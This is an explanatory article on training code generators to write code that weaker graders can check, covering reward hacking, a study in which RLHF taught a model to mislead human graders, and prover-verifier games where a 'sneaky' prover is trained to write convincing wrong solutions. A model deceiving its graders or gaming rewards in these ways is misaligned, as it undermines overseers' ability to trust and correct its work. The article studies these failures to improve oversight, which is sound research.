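# Training code generators to write code that weaker graders can check

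## What does it mean for a weaker grader to be able to check code?

A code generator is a language model that writes computer programs from requests in ordinary language. A grader, which can be a person or another model, judges whether each program does what the user requested. These judgments are used to train the generator and, after training, to decide whether to use its code. Generators have improved so much that graders often could not have written the code themselves. AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising a system that is more capable than its supervisor. One approach in programming is to train the generator to write code that a weaker grader can judge correctly. A weaker grader here is a smaller model, or a person short of time, who could not reliably have written the code.

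### How a grade turns into training

Developers first train a language model to predict text, including a great deal of source code. At that stage the model imitates, and it imitates common mistakes along with common solutions. Reinforcement learning then gives it a target. The generator receives a task $x$ and writes several programs $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for it. A grader assigns each program a number $r_i$, the reward. In one widely used form of the method, the training algorithm compares each reward with the mean $\bar r$ for that task and shifts the model's weights $\theta$ in the direction

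$$\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the generator writes program $y_i$ when it receives task $x$. In words, programs that scored above the average become more probable and programs that scored below it become less so.

Suppose a generator is asked to merge the intervals in a list that overlap or touch. The intervals are closed, meaning they contain both endpoints, so [1,2] and [2,3] share the point 2 and should become [1,3]. The generator writes eight programs, of which six are correct and two leave touching intervals separate. A grader who spots the fault gives six rewards of 1 and two of 0. The mean reward is 0.75, so each correct program is 0.25 above the mean and each faulty one is 0.75 below it, and the next round contains fewer faulty programs. If the grader misses the fault, all eight programs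 get a reward of 1. Every reward then equals the mean, and the generator learns nothing from the task. The result is worse if the grader also rejects one of the correct programs because it is hard to follow. The mean is then 0.875 and the two faulty programs are above it, so the update makes the fault more likely and the rejected correct program less likely.

This calculation doesn't use the ground truth, which is the best available verdict on whether the code is correct, such as the result of a large hidden test suite. The generator receives only the grade. Researchers hide the ground truth from the grader and use it to measure how often the grader errs.

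Grades can come from tests, reward models, model judges or people. Tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. They are cheap and consistent, but they miss failures on inputs that nobody thought to include. A reward model is a neural network that developers train on people's choices between pairs of outputs to predict which one a person would prefer, so it misses whatever those people overlooked. A model judge is a language model instructed to read the code and give a verdict. Grading by people is slow and expensive, but a person may know things about the purpose of the request that no test suite records. Training runs can combine these sources, but with any combination, a generator can sometimes score well without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking.

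### Why the grader is often the weaker party

Developers use weaker graders partly because expert review takes too long. Reading eight programs for each of ten thousand tasks, at five minutes per program, takes more than 6,600 hours for a single pass. No team of expert engineers will do that for every training run, so quick automatic checks and small models do most of the grading. Developers may also prefer a small model that they understand fairly well to a judge as capable as the generator, which might share the generator's blind spots. And the most capable generator in existence has, by definition, no stronger model to grade it.

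The shortage continues after training, when generators write code for companies. A change usually enters a company's shared codebase as a pull request, which a colleague reads and approves before it is merged. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, a Harvard study of 300 million work events at 718 firms, used differences in when firms adopted AI coding agents to estimate the agents' effects. Firms wrote more code, and review became the bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026) reports that the study estimated a 30% increase in lines of code but found no statistically significant change in the rate at which firms finished whole features. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, reports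 that the average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days. That interval includes the days a change spends waiting in a queue, so it is better evidence that reviewers are scarce than that the code is hard to judge. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also attribute the gap between code written and software released to human bottlenecks in the production chain.

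Scarcity does affect judgement, though, at least by reviewers' own account. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers report that the size and number of AI-driven changes strain their attention and lead to shallow or missed reviews. An engineer who needs an hour to find a fault but has only five minutes is, in practice, a weaker grader.

Checking a solution is sometimes easier than producing one. For example, anyone who can count to nine can check a completed sudoku. For programs, Rice's theorem rules out any general procedure that decides, for every possible program, whether its behaviour meets a given requirement. But a grader doesn't need to be able to check every possible program, because the generator can choose which one to write. Most tasks have many correct solutions, some far easier to check than others, and training for checkability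 relies on the generator being able to choose among them.

### Completeness and soundness

Checkability by a given grader requires both *completeness* and *soundness*. Completeness means that the generator produces correct work and the grader accepts it. Soundness means that the grader rejects incorrect work, including work written to persuade it. Either requirement is trivial alone, because a grader could accept all correct programs by approving everything, or be sound by rejecting everything. Research on prover-verifier training, which trains a generator and a weaker grader in alternation, defines both requirements formally.

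The clause about persuasion matters because training a generator against a grader can raise the grader's error rate. In an invented example, a generator writes 100 programs, of which 80 are correct by the ground truth. The grader accepts 76 of the correct programs and 6 of the 20 incorrect ones. Its false positive rate, the share of incorrect programs that it accepts, is 30%, and about 7% of the programs it accepts are wrong. Developers then train the generator further against this grader. The new generator still gets 80 programs right, but its mistakes are more plausible. The grader still accepts 76 correct programs, but it now accepts 18 of the 20 incorrect ones. The false positive rate is now 90%, and about 19% of the accepted programs are wrong. The number of accepted programs has also risen from 82 to 94, so a developer who watches only the reward would think the generator had improved.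 An error rate measured on ordinary mistakes is therefore weak evidence of soundness. To judge soundness, developers need the error rate on the mistakes that the generator makes after training against that grader.

Whether code is checkable therefore depends on both the program and the grader. A senior engineer with a debugger may be able to check a program that a small model reading it once cannot. Researchers also use the term *legibility* for how easily and accurately a person or weaker model can judge whether an output is correct. Legibility comes in degrees and takes the grader's effort into account. *Readability*, by contrast, is how easy code is to read and follow, whether or not it is correct.

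### One fault, written twice

The interval task shows how these properties come apart. Here is a program for it in Python:

```python
def merge(intervals):
    merged = []
    for start, end in sorted(intervals):
        if merged and start < merged[-1][1]:
            merged[-1][1] = max(merged[-1][1], end)
        else:
            merged.append([start, end])
    return merged
```

The function sorts the intervals by their starting points and goes through them in order. If the next interval starts before the last merged one ends, the function extends the last one; otherwise it begins a new one. The fourth line wrongly uses a strict comparison (`<`), so an interval that starts exactly where the previous one ends counts as separate. Given [1,2] and [2,3], the function returns both unchanged. Replacing `<` with `<=` fixes this.

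The second program has the same fault and returns the same output for every list of intervals:

```python
def merge(v):
    v, r = sorted(v), []
    while v:
        a, b = v.pop(0)
        while v and not v[0][0] - b >= 0:
            b = max(b, v.pop(0)[1])
        r += [[a, b]]
    return r
```

The strict comparison is now written as a subtraction, a test against zero and a negation. Fixing the bug now means removing an equals sign instead of adding one. A grader who half remembers that the correct solution has "or equal" in it will find `>=` on the fifth line and may feel reassured by the character that causes the bug.

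The first version is easy to read but wrong. A hurried grader notices sensible names, a familiar sort-and-scan pattern and a short loop, none of which bears on the fault, and this tidiness may well speed the approval. But the clarity also helps a grader who thinks to ask what happens when two endpoints are equal, because they can find the answer in one line within a few seconds.

In the second version, the hurried grader notices single-letter names, a list that shrinks while the loop runs, and a condition that is hard to work out mentally. Rejecting the code for these reasons would be the right verdict, but for a poor reason. Deleting the equals sign would make the function correct, but it would look just as bad and the same grader would reject it again, so the verdict gives no information about correctness. This grader cannot judge the repaired version, even though it is correct. The clear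 version is readable enough for the grader to judge, but the grader still might not do so.

Running the code exposes the fault only if the test includes an interval that ends exactly where the next begins, and even then neither version crashes or prints a warning. Both versions correctly merge [1,3], [2,6] and [8,10] into [1,6] and [8,10], and both handle nested intervals and an empty list. Galiani, López and Sosa (2026), in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, call such errors silent failures, in which the script runs but returns a wrong value. In their experiments on statistical programming for economists, moving from a chatbot to an agent removed almost all the loud failures, in which the script stops or leaves results out, but only about half of the silent ones, so most of the remaining errors were ones that a quick run does not reveal.

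Many reviewers seem to work at about this depth. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, sponsored by a vendor of AI review tools. While 82% said that developers still review most or all AI-written code by hand, 58% said they understand the intent of the code without following every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Both versions of the interval function are visibly meant to merge intervals, and whether touching intervals count is a detail that such reviewers could miss.

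### Changing the generator

Developers can improve checking by strengthening the grader or by training the generator. To strengthen the grader, they can use a larger model, allow it more time, let it execute the code, or add another model that points out suspected faults. Companies already do some of this, and 47% of the respondents in Kerner's article said that their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those same agents wrote, which adds little if author and reviewer misread the request in the same way. Training the generator leaves the grader's ability roughly fixed and changes the code it receives. Developers can also combine the two approaches, as prover-verifier training does. They can evaluate a better grader by counting how many more faults it finds in the same code. Evaluating a generator trained to be checkable involves measuring whether the same grader now judges more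 accurately, how much ability the generator lost (the *legibility tax*), and whether its remaining mistakes have become harder to see.

Developers can ask the generator for clearer code, an explanation, or tests. In the interval task, clearer code would make the comparison easy to see, but the grader would still have to think of the equal case. An explanation such as "intervals that share an endpoint are merged" would direct the grader to the right case, but the generator can write that sentence above either faulty version, so the grader still has to compare it with the code. A single test, that [1,2] and [2,3] give [1,3], would settle the question if the generator includes it and states the expected answer correctly.

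The generator can go further and supply a machine-checked proof that the function meets a specification for every possible input. The specification states precisely what the code must do, and a small trusted program verifies each step of the proof. The grader then doesn't have to follow the code, but still has to judge whether the specification captures the request. Finally, the generator can divide its work into smaller units. For example, it could move the comparison into a one-line function that checks whether two intervals touch. The grader could then judge each piece separately before checking that they fit together.

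## What happens to code when training rewards only what a weak grader notices?

Ordinary training rewards the generator when the grader accepts its program, without requiring an explanation, a proof or a division into units. Anything the grader overlooks has no effect on the reward. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge programs that a model wrote before and after such training. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model earns rewards for outputs that people, or an automatic stand-in for them, rate highly.

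The experiment involves three rewards. $R^*$ is what developers want, here correctness. $R^{\text{human}}$ is the verdict of a person with limited time. $R^{\text{train}}$ is an inexpensive substitute for that person, which developers optimise in training. If the substitute and the person miss similar errors, training can raise both $R^{\text{train}}$ and $R^{\text{human}}$ while leaving $R^*$ unchanged.

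### Two easy tests in place of a person

The generator was DeepSeek-Coder-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. Wen and colleagues first trained it to imitate reference solutions from APPS, a collection of algorithmic programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot study of how people evaluate code. Participants mostly wrote small tests, 2.4 per program on average, and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The researchers designed the training reward to imitate this behaviour. A program earned 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise, where the simplest tests were those that the starting model's programs passed most often. The researchers then trained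 the generator on this reward with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the model.

The substitute resembled a human grader fairly well. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 between two people's verdicts. The full test suite's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.49 with people's, so people's judgements followed the two easy tests more closely than they followed correctness.

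Such a reward is easy to earn. If the two simplest tests for the interval task were an empty list and the list [1,3], [2,6], [8,10], both faulty functions from the previous section would receive the same reward as a correct one.

### What the graders accepted

Ten university students in computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, judged programs for 250 problems. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. They did not know which model had written each program. Pay depended on accuracy, from $9 for a fully confident correct verdict down to $1 for a fully confident wrong one.

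Wen and colleagues found that approval was 14.3 percentage points higher after training, while correctness had barely changed. The students' overall error rate, which counts wrong programs accepted and correct programs rejected, rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, where tossing a coin would give 50%. On problems where the models from before and after training both wrote wrong programs, the false positive rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

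Approval rose by 14.3 points and the error rate by 14.4. Approving more correct programs would have lowered the error rate, while approving more wrong ones would have raised it. If the share of correct programs had not changed at all, practically all of the net gain in approval must have come from wrong programs.

The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. They also had some doubts. They accepted most of the additional wrong programs with 75% confidence rather than 100%, perhaps because they knew that the problems were hard.

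For someone who uses the accepted code, the important figure is how much of it is wrong. Let $c$ be the share of programs that are correct, $a$ the share of correct programs that the grader accepts, and $f$ the false positive rate. The share of accepted programs that are wrong is then

$$\frac{(1-c)\,f}{c\,a + (1-c)\,f}.$$

If half of 1,000 programs are correct and graders accept 90% of those, they accept 450 correct programs both before and after training. Neither assumption comes from the study. Graders also accept 148 wrong programs before training, about 25% of everything accepted, and about 240 after training, or about 35%. The total accepted rises from 598 to roughly 690.

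### How wrong programs got through

The students' tests account for much of the effect. Wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first test a student wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all of a student's tests, usually three to five. In one pair of programs for the same problem, the starting model's program passed 58.3% of the full suite and the trained model's passed only 26.8%, but only the trained model's program passed the student's tests. Training never included these tests, but rewarding the model for passing two particular easy tests made it better at passing the kind of test a hurried person writes.

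The code also became harder to read. Among incorrect programs, those from the trained model had fewer helper functions (small named functions that each do part of the job) and higher cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of independent paths through a function. The count starts at 1 and rises by 1 for every point where execution can branch, such as an `if`, a loop, or an `and` inside a condition. The measure ignores names and phrasing, so it captures only part of what makes code hard to judge. Both versions of the interval function from the previous section score 4, although one is much easier to follow.

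Wen and colleagues argue that the two changes reinforced each other. When a program had a clear structure, students could find the fault by reading. In the pair above, the starting model had put a key step in a separate function, where the error was easy to find. The trained model's program used nested loops and conditions with no helper functions. Students who couldn't follow the logic relied on tests instead, which the training had prepared the generator to pass.

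The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that reviewers look for first. Students often started by looking for code that would fail at the edge of a list. For a problem about giving change to a queue of cinema customers, the starting model's program looked up the previous two customers without checking that there were any, and graders rejected it because of that line. The trained model's program included this check but was still wrong, so graders had one less clue that it was incorrect.

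Wen and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activations, to pick out incorrect programs. The probe did little better than chance on the generator trained with the two-test reward. Earlier researchers had used a similar probe on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in its instructions, and that probe scored 99.3% on a scale where chance is 50%.

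### The same training with the full test suite

Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a reward for passing every APPS test, and students judged the resulting programs on 160 of the 250 problems. This time, training improved correctness. The false positive rate rose much less than it had with the two-test reward, and the students' confidence better predicted whether they were right.

This control suggests that the damage came from the gap between the reward and correctness, since reinforcement learning on a better reward misled people far less. Developers who have a thorough test suite should therefore train on it rather than on a sample of easy tests. But they often don't have one, and a faulty suite can reward wrong code. Rewarding correctness also doesn't encourage the generator to keep its code legible. In school mathematics, training on correctness alone made solutions harder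 for people to check, as the next section describes.

### How far to trust the result

The programming result comes from ten graders. Nine of them made more errors on the trained model's programs, and a paired test across graders gave p = 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. A different result from one grader could have pushed it above the threshold. The graders were competent students, and the study did not vary their skill. A professional engineer might do better in the same ten minutes. The generator is small and old, and the tasks are self-contained puzzles, unlike changes to a large codebase.

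The reward was also narrower than most developers would choose. Its two tests were fixed for each problem, whereas a human grader can read a program and write a test aimed at its weak point. The experiment is best read as showing what happens when a grader's checks are predictable and nothing else contributes to the reward. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) describes the same pressure in current coding agents, which edit files and run commands by themselves. According to the team, every practical check is a proxy for what people intend, and optimisation widens the gap between the two. The result can be reward hacking or a saturated reward that no longer separates better work from worse.

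Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious challenge in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in the ICLR conference's 2026 blog-post track. They argue that much of the effect may come from bugs in the training set-up. Their strongest evidence is from the other half of the original study, in which a model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. The training code cut the stories so short that in about 86 to 88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer, and the reward model was never given the story. With full stories, a newer model and revised prompts, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared.

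For programming, Chandna and colleagues found milder problems and did not rerun the training. The training code truncated roughly 30 to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A tight limit could by itself favour dense code, since every helper function uses up tokens, and the loss of readability would then be partly an accident of the configuration. They also measured the starting model's accuracy at 35%. If we use that figure instead of one half in the formula above, and still assume that 90% of correct programs are accepted, wrong programs rise from about 38% of accepted code to about 50%.

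An earlier version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. They say that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they built flaws into the reward on purpose to simulate weak supervision but never rewarded deceiving people. The second point is fair for programming, where the paper describes the two-test reward openly, but it fits less well with the paper's description of its methods as standard practice. The critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the programming effect, and the full-suite control supports them. If the control ran under the same token limits, as one would expect, those limits cannot explain why the model trained on the two-test reward misled people so much more. But the critics did not repeat the human study in either version, so the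 evidence for the size of the effect on code still comes from one experiment.

### Structure in newer models' code

Evidence on more recent models mostly concerns the shape of their code, without measuring whether people misjudge it. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, gave coding agents running on 15 different models a series of 36 problems. The agent writes a program for an initial specification and then extends its own code as the specification grows, for 196 stages in all. Hidden tests check correctness. Separately, the benchmark measures *verbosity*, the share of lines that duplicate other code or match known wasteful patterns, and *structural erosion*, the extent to which complexity piles up in functions that are already complex. To calculate erosion, each function $f$ gets a mass

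$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{SLOC(f)},$$

where $CC$ is cyclomatic complexity and $SLOC$ is the number of source lines. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions whose complexity exceeds 10.

The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and 2.0 times as eroded as code in 473 open-source Python repositories. Erosion increased during 77% of runs, and verbosity during 75.5%. Instructions to write cleaner code lowered both at the start but did not slow their growth. A reviewer of such code has to read longer functions with more branches at every stage, even when the number of passing tests holds steady.

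It is much less clear that newer models write worse code. Orlanski and colleagues found that erosion fell from 0.73 to 0.49 and verbosity from 0.50 to 0.32 between GPT 5.2 Codex and GPT 5.5. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, erosion rose from 0.70 to 0.76 and verbosity from 0.43 to 0.48, but these increases were small relative to the variation in scores between problems. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared 13 current models and found that more capable models wrote more maintainable code. It also cites a study of GitHub projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor, in which output rose temporarily but code complexity rose and stayed high. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models and projects also differ in many other ways.

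Controlled training experiments give more direct evidence of the cause. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to repair faulty programs from programming contests. They told the model to "correct the buggy code and not rewrite everything from scratch", but they rewarded the baseline version only for passing the tests. The baseline became more accurate at fixing bugs, but it also began rewriting whole programs. They measured this by edit distance, the number of tokens inserted or deleted between the faulty program and the fix. The baseline's edit distances were very large, while those of human fixes were small. A reviewer can often check a one-line fix by reading that line, but has to check all of a rewritten program, including the parts that worked before.

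The effect on code length varies. *Decomposer* (2026) describes a model trained to turn digital music files into programs that reproduce them. Without a reward for readability, the model wrote programs that matched the music better but were often verbose, close to listing every note. In *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026), a model earned rewards for formulating optimisation problems that a solver could solve correctly. As its accuracy improved, its reasoning before each answer grew longer, but its code stayed about the same length.

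Reward models trained on human preferences tend to give longer responses higher scores, and GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares each response with others to the same task, has a bias that lengthens responses, especially incorrect ones. The researchers who found these biases did not study code quality directly, and Kadam knows of no direct measurement of whether longer reasoning leads to longer code. In the second result above, which covers only optimisation problems, it did not. Length is also an imperfect guide to difficulty, since another study in Kadam's review found that models' programs tend to be shorter than reference solutions but more complicated.

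Training can also make code simpler. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) reports that training on examples of simple code, and then on pairs in which the simpler program was preferred, lowered cyclomatic complexity among solutions that passed all their tests. However, the preference stage could reduce the share of programs that passed.

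## How does prover-verifier training work, and what did it show?

Prover-verifier training includes the grader's judgement in the reward, whereas training a generator to prefer simple programs rewards a feature of the code in the hope that graders will judge it better. A strong model, the *prover*, gets the highest reward when its work is correct and a weaker model, the *verifier*, accepts it. Between rounds, developers retrain the verifier on the prover's latest attempts to fool it. The prover corresponds to the generator and the verifier to the weaker grader, although the main experiment used school mathematics rather than code.

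### Why the verifier has to commit first

Prover-verifier training is based on interactive proofs, a topic in complexity theory, in which a trusted verifier with little computing power exchanges messages with a powerful but untrusted prover. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play both roles. They rewarded the verifier for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the prover for getting the verifier to answer yes, even when the correct answer was no. In one toy task, the question was whether a small image contained a blue plus sign. The verifier could look at only part of the image, and the prover could suggest where to look. The networks learned a procedure in which the prover sent coordinates and the verifier answered yes only if it found a blue plus there. When the researchers froze this verifier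 and kept optimising the prover against it, the verifier's yes answers remained correct, whereas a verifier trained with a purely cooperative prover accepted every false claim.

Whether such a procedure can emerge depends on which network chooses its strategy first. If the prover does, the verifier can then learn to use any information in the messages, so the prover does best by sending uninformative ones. If half the true answers are yes, an uninformed verifier puts 50% on yes every time, and the prover's loss (the negative logarithm of that probability) is 0.69. If informative messages let the verifier put 99% on yes when the true answer is yes and 1% when it is no, the prover's average loss rises to 2.3. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of burying facts in noise.

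If the verifier first commits to a rule such as "accept only if a plus is visible", the prover gains by supplying real evidence whenever it exists. The verifier must also commit before it receives the problem. Otherwise it could adopt a rule that always gives that problem's correct answer. If both choose simultaneously, a good procedure is stable once they reach it, but so is an arrangement in which the verifier ignores the prover. Anil and colleagues proved that when the verifier commits first and the problem arrives afterwards, the equilibria of the game are exactly the complete and sound procedures.

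### When a prover counts as checkable

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, adapted the game to large language models. The prover receives a word problem $x$, which has one known right answer, and writes a solution $z$ with step-by-step reasoning and a final answer. Let $c(x,z)$ be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The verifier reads the problem and the solution and returns a score $v(x,z)$ between 0 and 1, estimating the probability that the final answer is right.

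A prover $\pi$ from a family of models $\mathcal{H}$ is checkable by the verifier $v$ if two conditions hold:

$$\textbf{Completeness:}\quad \forall x:\; c(x,\pi(x)) = 1 \;\text{ and }\; v(x,\pi(x)) = 1$$

$$\textbf{Soundness:}\quad \forall \pi' \in \mathcal{H},\ \forall x:\; c(x,\pi'(x)) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; v(x,\pi'(x)) = 0$$

Completeness means that the prover gets every problem right and the verifier fully accepts every solution. Soundness means that the verifier gives a score of zero to every wrong solution from any prover in the family, including any that training has made deceptive. The provers in this family have the same size and architecture and were trained in similar ways. Kirchner and colleagues restrict soundness to this family because the verifier only has to withstand the kind of model whose answers people will use. A verifier that is sound in this sense may still fail against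 a larger prover.

Their completeness condition requires the prover both to solve the problem and to write a solution the verifier can check, and one might want to keep these requirements separate. A prover that fails on a few hard problems is incomplete by this definition, even if its solutions to all the others are perfectly checkable. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object that this is unnatural, and require only that the verifier accept the prover's solution whenever it is correct. A prover that is always wrong trivially meets Kim and Lee's condition, so anyone using that condition has to measure accuracy separately.

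No neural network satisfies either version on every problem, so in their experiments Kirchner and colleagues looked for an approximation, with a prover that is usually right and a verifier that accepts most of the prover's correct solutions but few of the wrong solutions that a limited amount of optimisation can find.

### Helpful and sneaky roles

The prover is a single model whose instructions assign it one of two roles. In the helpful role $h$, it should write a correct and convincing solution, and in the sneaky role $s$, a wrong but convincing one. Under the sneaky instructions, the model must include a subtle flaw that changes the answer and must not point it out. These instructions describe the flawed solution as a study aid for the user and include a warning that an obvious flaw will get negative feedback.

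The verifier's loss measures how far its scores are from the truth, with half the weight on helpful solutions and half on sneaky ones. The prover's reward is

$$R_P = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\, r\big(v(x,h(x)),\; c(x,h(x))\big) \;+\; \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\, r\big(v(x,s(x)),\; 1-c(x,s(x))\big).$$

The reward function $r(v,q)$ takes the verifier's score $v$ and a number $q$, which is 1 if the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and 0 if it doesn't. Any solution that suits its role must receive a higher reward than any solution that doesn't, whatever the verifier's scores. Among solutions that suit their role, those with higher scores must receive higher rewards.

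Kirchner and colleagues link this game to checkability with a theorem about *Stackelberg equilibria*. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then chooses its best response. The outcome is an equilibrium if the leader, anticipating that response, could not have done better with another strategy. The verifier is the leader here. According to the theorem, the verifier and the two prover roles are in equilibrium if and only if completeness and soundness hold.

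To prove this, first suppose that both conditions hold. The helpful role already earns the highest possible reward because its solution is correct and scores 1. The sneaky role can't raise its reward because every wrong solution scores 0 and a correct one would not fit the role. The verifier's loss is already zero, so none of the three can gain by changing strategy.

Suppose the prover and verifier are in equilibrium and the verifier's loss is zero. The helpful role must be giving correct answers, because it could get more reward by replacing a wrong answer with a correct one. The verifier must fully accept those answers, or its loss would not be zero, which establishes completeness. For soundness, suppose some wrong solution scored above zero. The sneaky role would get more reward by writing it, and the verifier would then have a loss. The verifier must therefore give a score of zero to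 every wrong solution the sneaky role could write, including those no prover has written yet.

### Where the assumptions fail

The theorem assumes that $\mathcal{H}$ contains every deterministic mapping from problems to solutions, so that the prover can switch to any solution with a higher reward. Language models sample their output, and a given architecture can represent only some of these mappings. A sneaky prover may therefore miss a weakness that exists, leaving a verifier that was never fooled in training but is still unsound. Training is also not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium when both players are neural networks, and Kirchner and colleagues expect only an approximate, local one.

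The proof also assumes that some verifier achieves zero loss, as a perfect judge of every solution would. But the method is interesting because the verifier is weak, and a small model may have no setting of its weights that achieves zero loss. The theorem doesn't establish how weak a verifier can be, so that question is left to experiment.

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, also criticize the game's structure. They show that the earlier result by Anil and colleagues depends on its restrictions on the players' strategies. They construct a problem for which, without those restrictions, a good procedure exists but being in equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for having found one. In their view, Kirchner and colleagues' protocol inherits these weaknesses. They also distinguish between a verifier with a low average error, which standard training aims for,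 and one that is hard to fool on any input, which soundness requires.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the classical theory models the verifier as an algorithm that executes every check exactly, whereas a person reviewing a model's answer can make mistakes. Even a perfect procedure would give less protection if a hurried reviewer didn't fully carry it out.

### One round of training

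The prover and the verifier both came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main runs the verifier used about one thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Both models had received light training on written mathematics. The problems came from a standard collection of grade-school word problems, plus 100,000 that ChatGPT had generated. The researchers trained the prover on one half of the problems and the verifier on the other.

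Each round begins with the verifier. The researchers collect solutions to the verifier's problems, half of them correct and half wrong. In the first round, these come from the prover as it was before any reinforcement learning, so the wrong ones contain only ordinary mistakes. In training, the verifier's score $V$ can be any real number. Given a correct solution $z^+$ and a wrong solution $z^-$ to the same problem, training lowers the pairwise loss

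$$-\log \sigma\big(V(x,z^+) - V(x,z^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The loss is 0.13 if the verifier scores the correct solution 2 points higher than the wrong one, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 2.13 if it scores the wrong one 2 points higher. This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score for a problem would not change it. The researchers therefore add a small penalty on the square of each score to keep the scores centred on zero.

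Next, the researchers train the prover. For each problem, they randomly assign it one of the two roles, and it writes a batch of solutions in that role. The new verifier scores the solutions, and an automatic check compares each final answer with the known one. The researchers use the score and the check to compute a reward, then update the prover with PPO, the algorithm that Wen and colleagues used on their code generator. A small penalty discourages the prover from moving far from its starting point.

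The prover's phase can end once the prover, in its sneaky role, has learned to write wrong solutions that score as well as correct ones. The researchers then replace part of the verifier's training data with solutions from the new prover, labelled correct or wrong, and start another round. Both models restart from their original weights, and only the data differ between rounds. A trick that fooled the verifier in one round appears among its labelled wrong solutions in the next, so the sneaky prover has to find another.

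### A reward that puts persuasion first

Kirchner and colleagues tried several rewards and got the best results from one they call *signed relative convincingness*. Let $d_i$ be the verifier's score for solution $z_i$ minus the mean score of its batch. Let $a_i$ be $+1$ if the solution suits the role and $-1$ if it doesn't. Then

$$R_i = \begin{cases} a_i\,d_i & \text{when } d_i > 0,\\ -1 & \text{when } d_i \le 0. \end{cases}$$

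The table shows rewards for an invented batch of four solutions in the helpful role, where the mean score is 0.5. The last column uses an alternative reward, *correctness-gated convincingness*, which equals the verifier's raw score if the solution suits the role and $-2$ if it doesn't.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Score minus mean | Signed relative reward | Correctness-gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
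| Correct | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Correct | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −2 |

Under the signed relative reward, the third solution, which is correct but unconvincing, earns less than the second, which is wrong but mildly convincing, and no more than the fourth, which is wrong and unconvincing. This breaks the theorem's requirement that every solution suited to its role earn more than every solution that isn't. For example, a correct interval function with single-letter names and a tangled condition could earn less than a tidy one with a bug. The prover can avoid the penalty only by writing solutions that are both correct and easier for the verifier to accept, which creates most of the pressure towards legibility. The same rule plausibly reduces accuracy somewhat, since it discourages correct solutions to which the verifier gives low scores.

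In the sneaky role, the first two rewards would switch signs, so the convincing correct solution would earn −1.5 and the convincing wrong one would earn 0.5. The two solutions below the mean would still earn −1.

The correctness-gated reward trained worse, although it looks safer and fits the theorem much better. The number of steps the sneaky role needed to fool the verifier did not rise consistently from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles developed different styles early in training. If so, a verifier could score well by recognising the style instead of checking the mathematics, because helpful solutions are mostly correct and sneaky ones are mostly wrong.

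To test this, they trained a very small classifier to tell helpful from sneaky solutions. With the signed relative reward, the classifier was almost perfect by the end of the first round but stayed close to chance in the last. With the correctness-gated reward, it could easily tell the two apart throughout. These results fit their explanation, although they didn't tune the second reward as thoroughly and ran no human study of it. Any verifier trained on the output of two differently instructed generators can learn to rely on signs of which generator wrote a solution, and it may look robust until those signs disappear.

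### What training on correctness alone did

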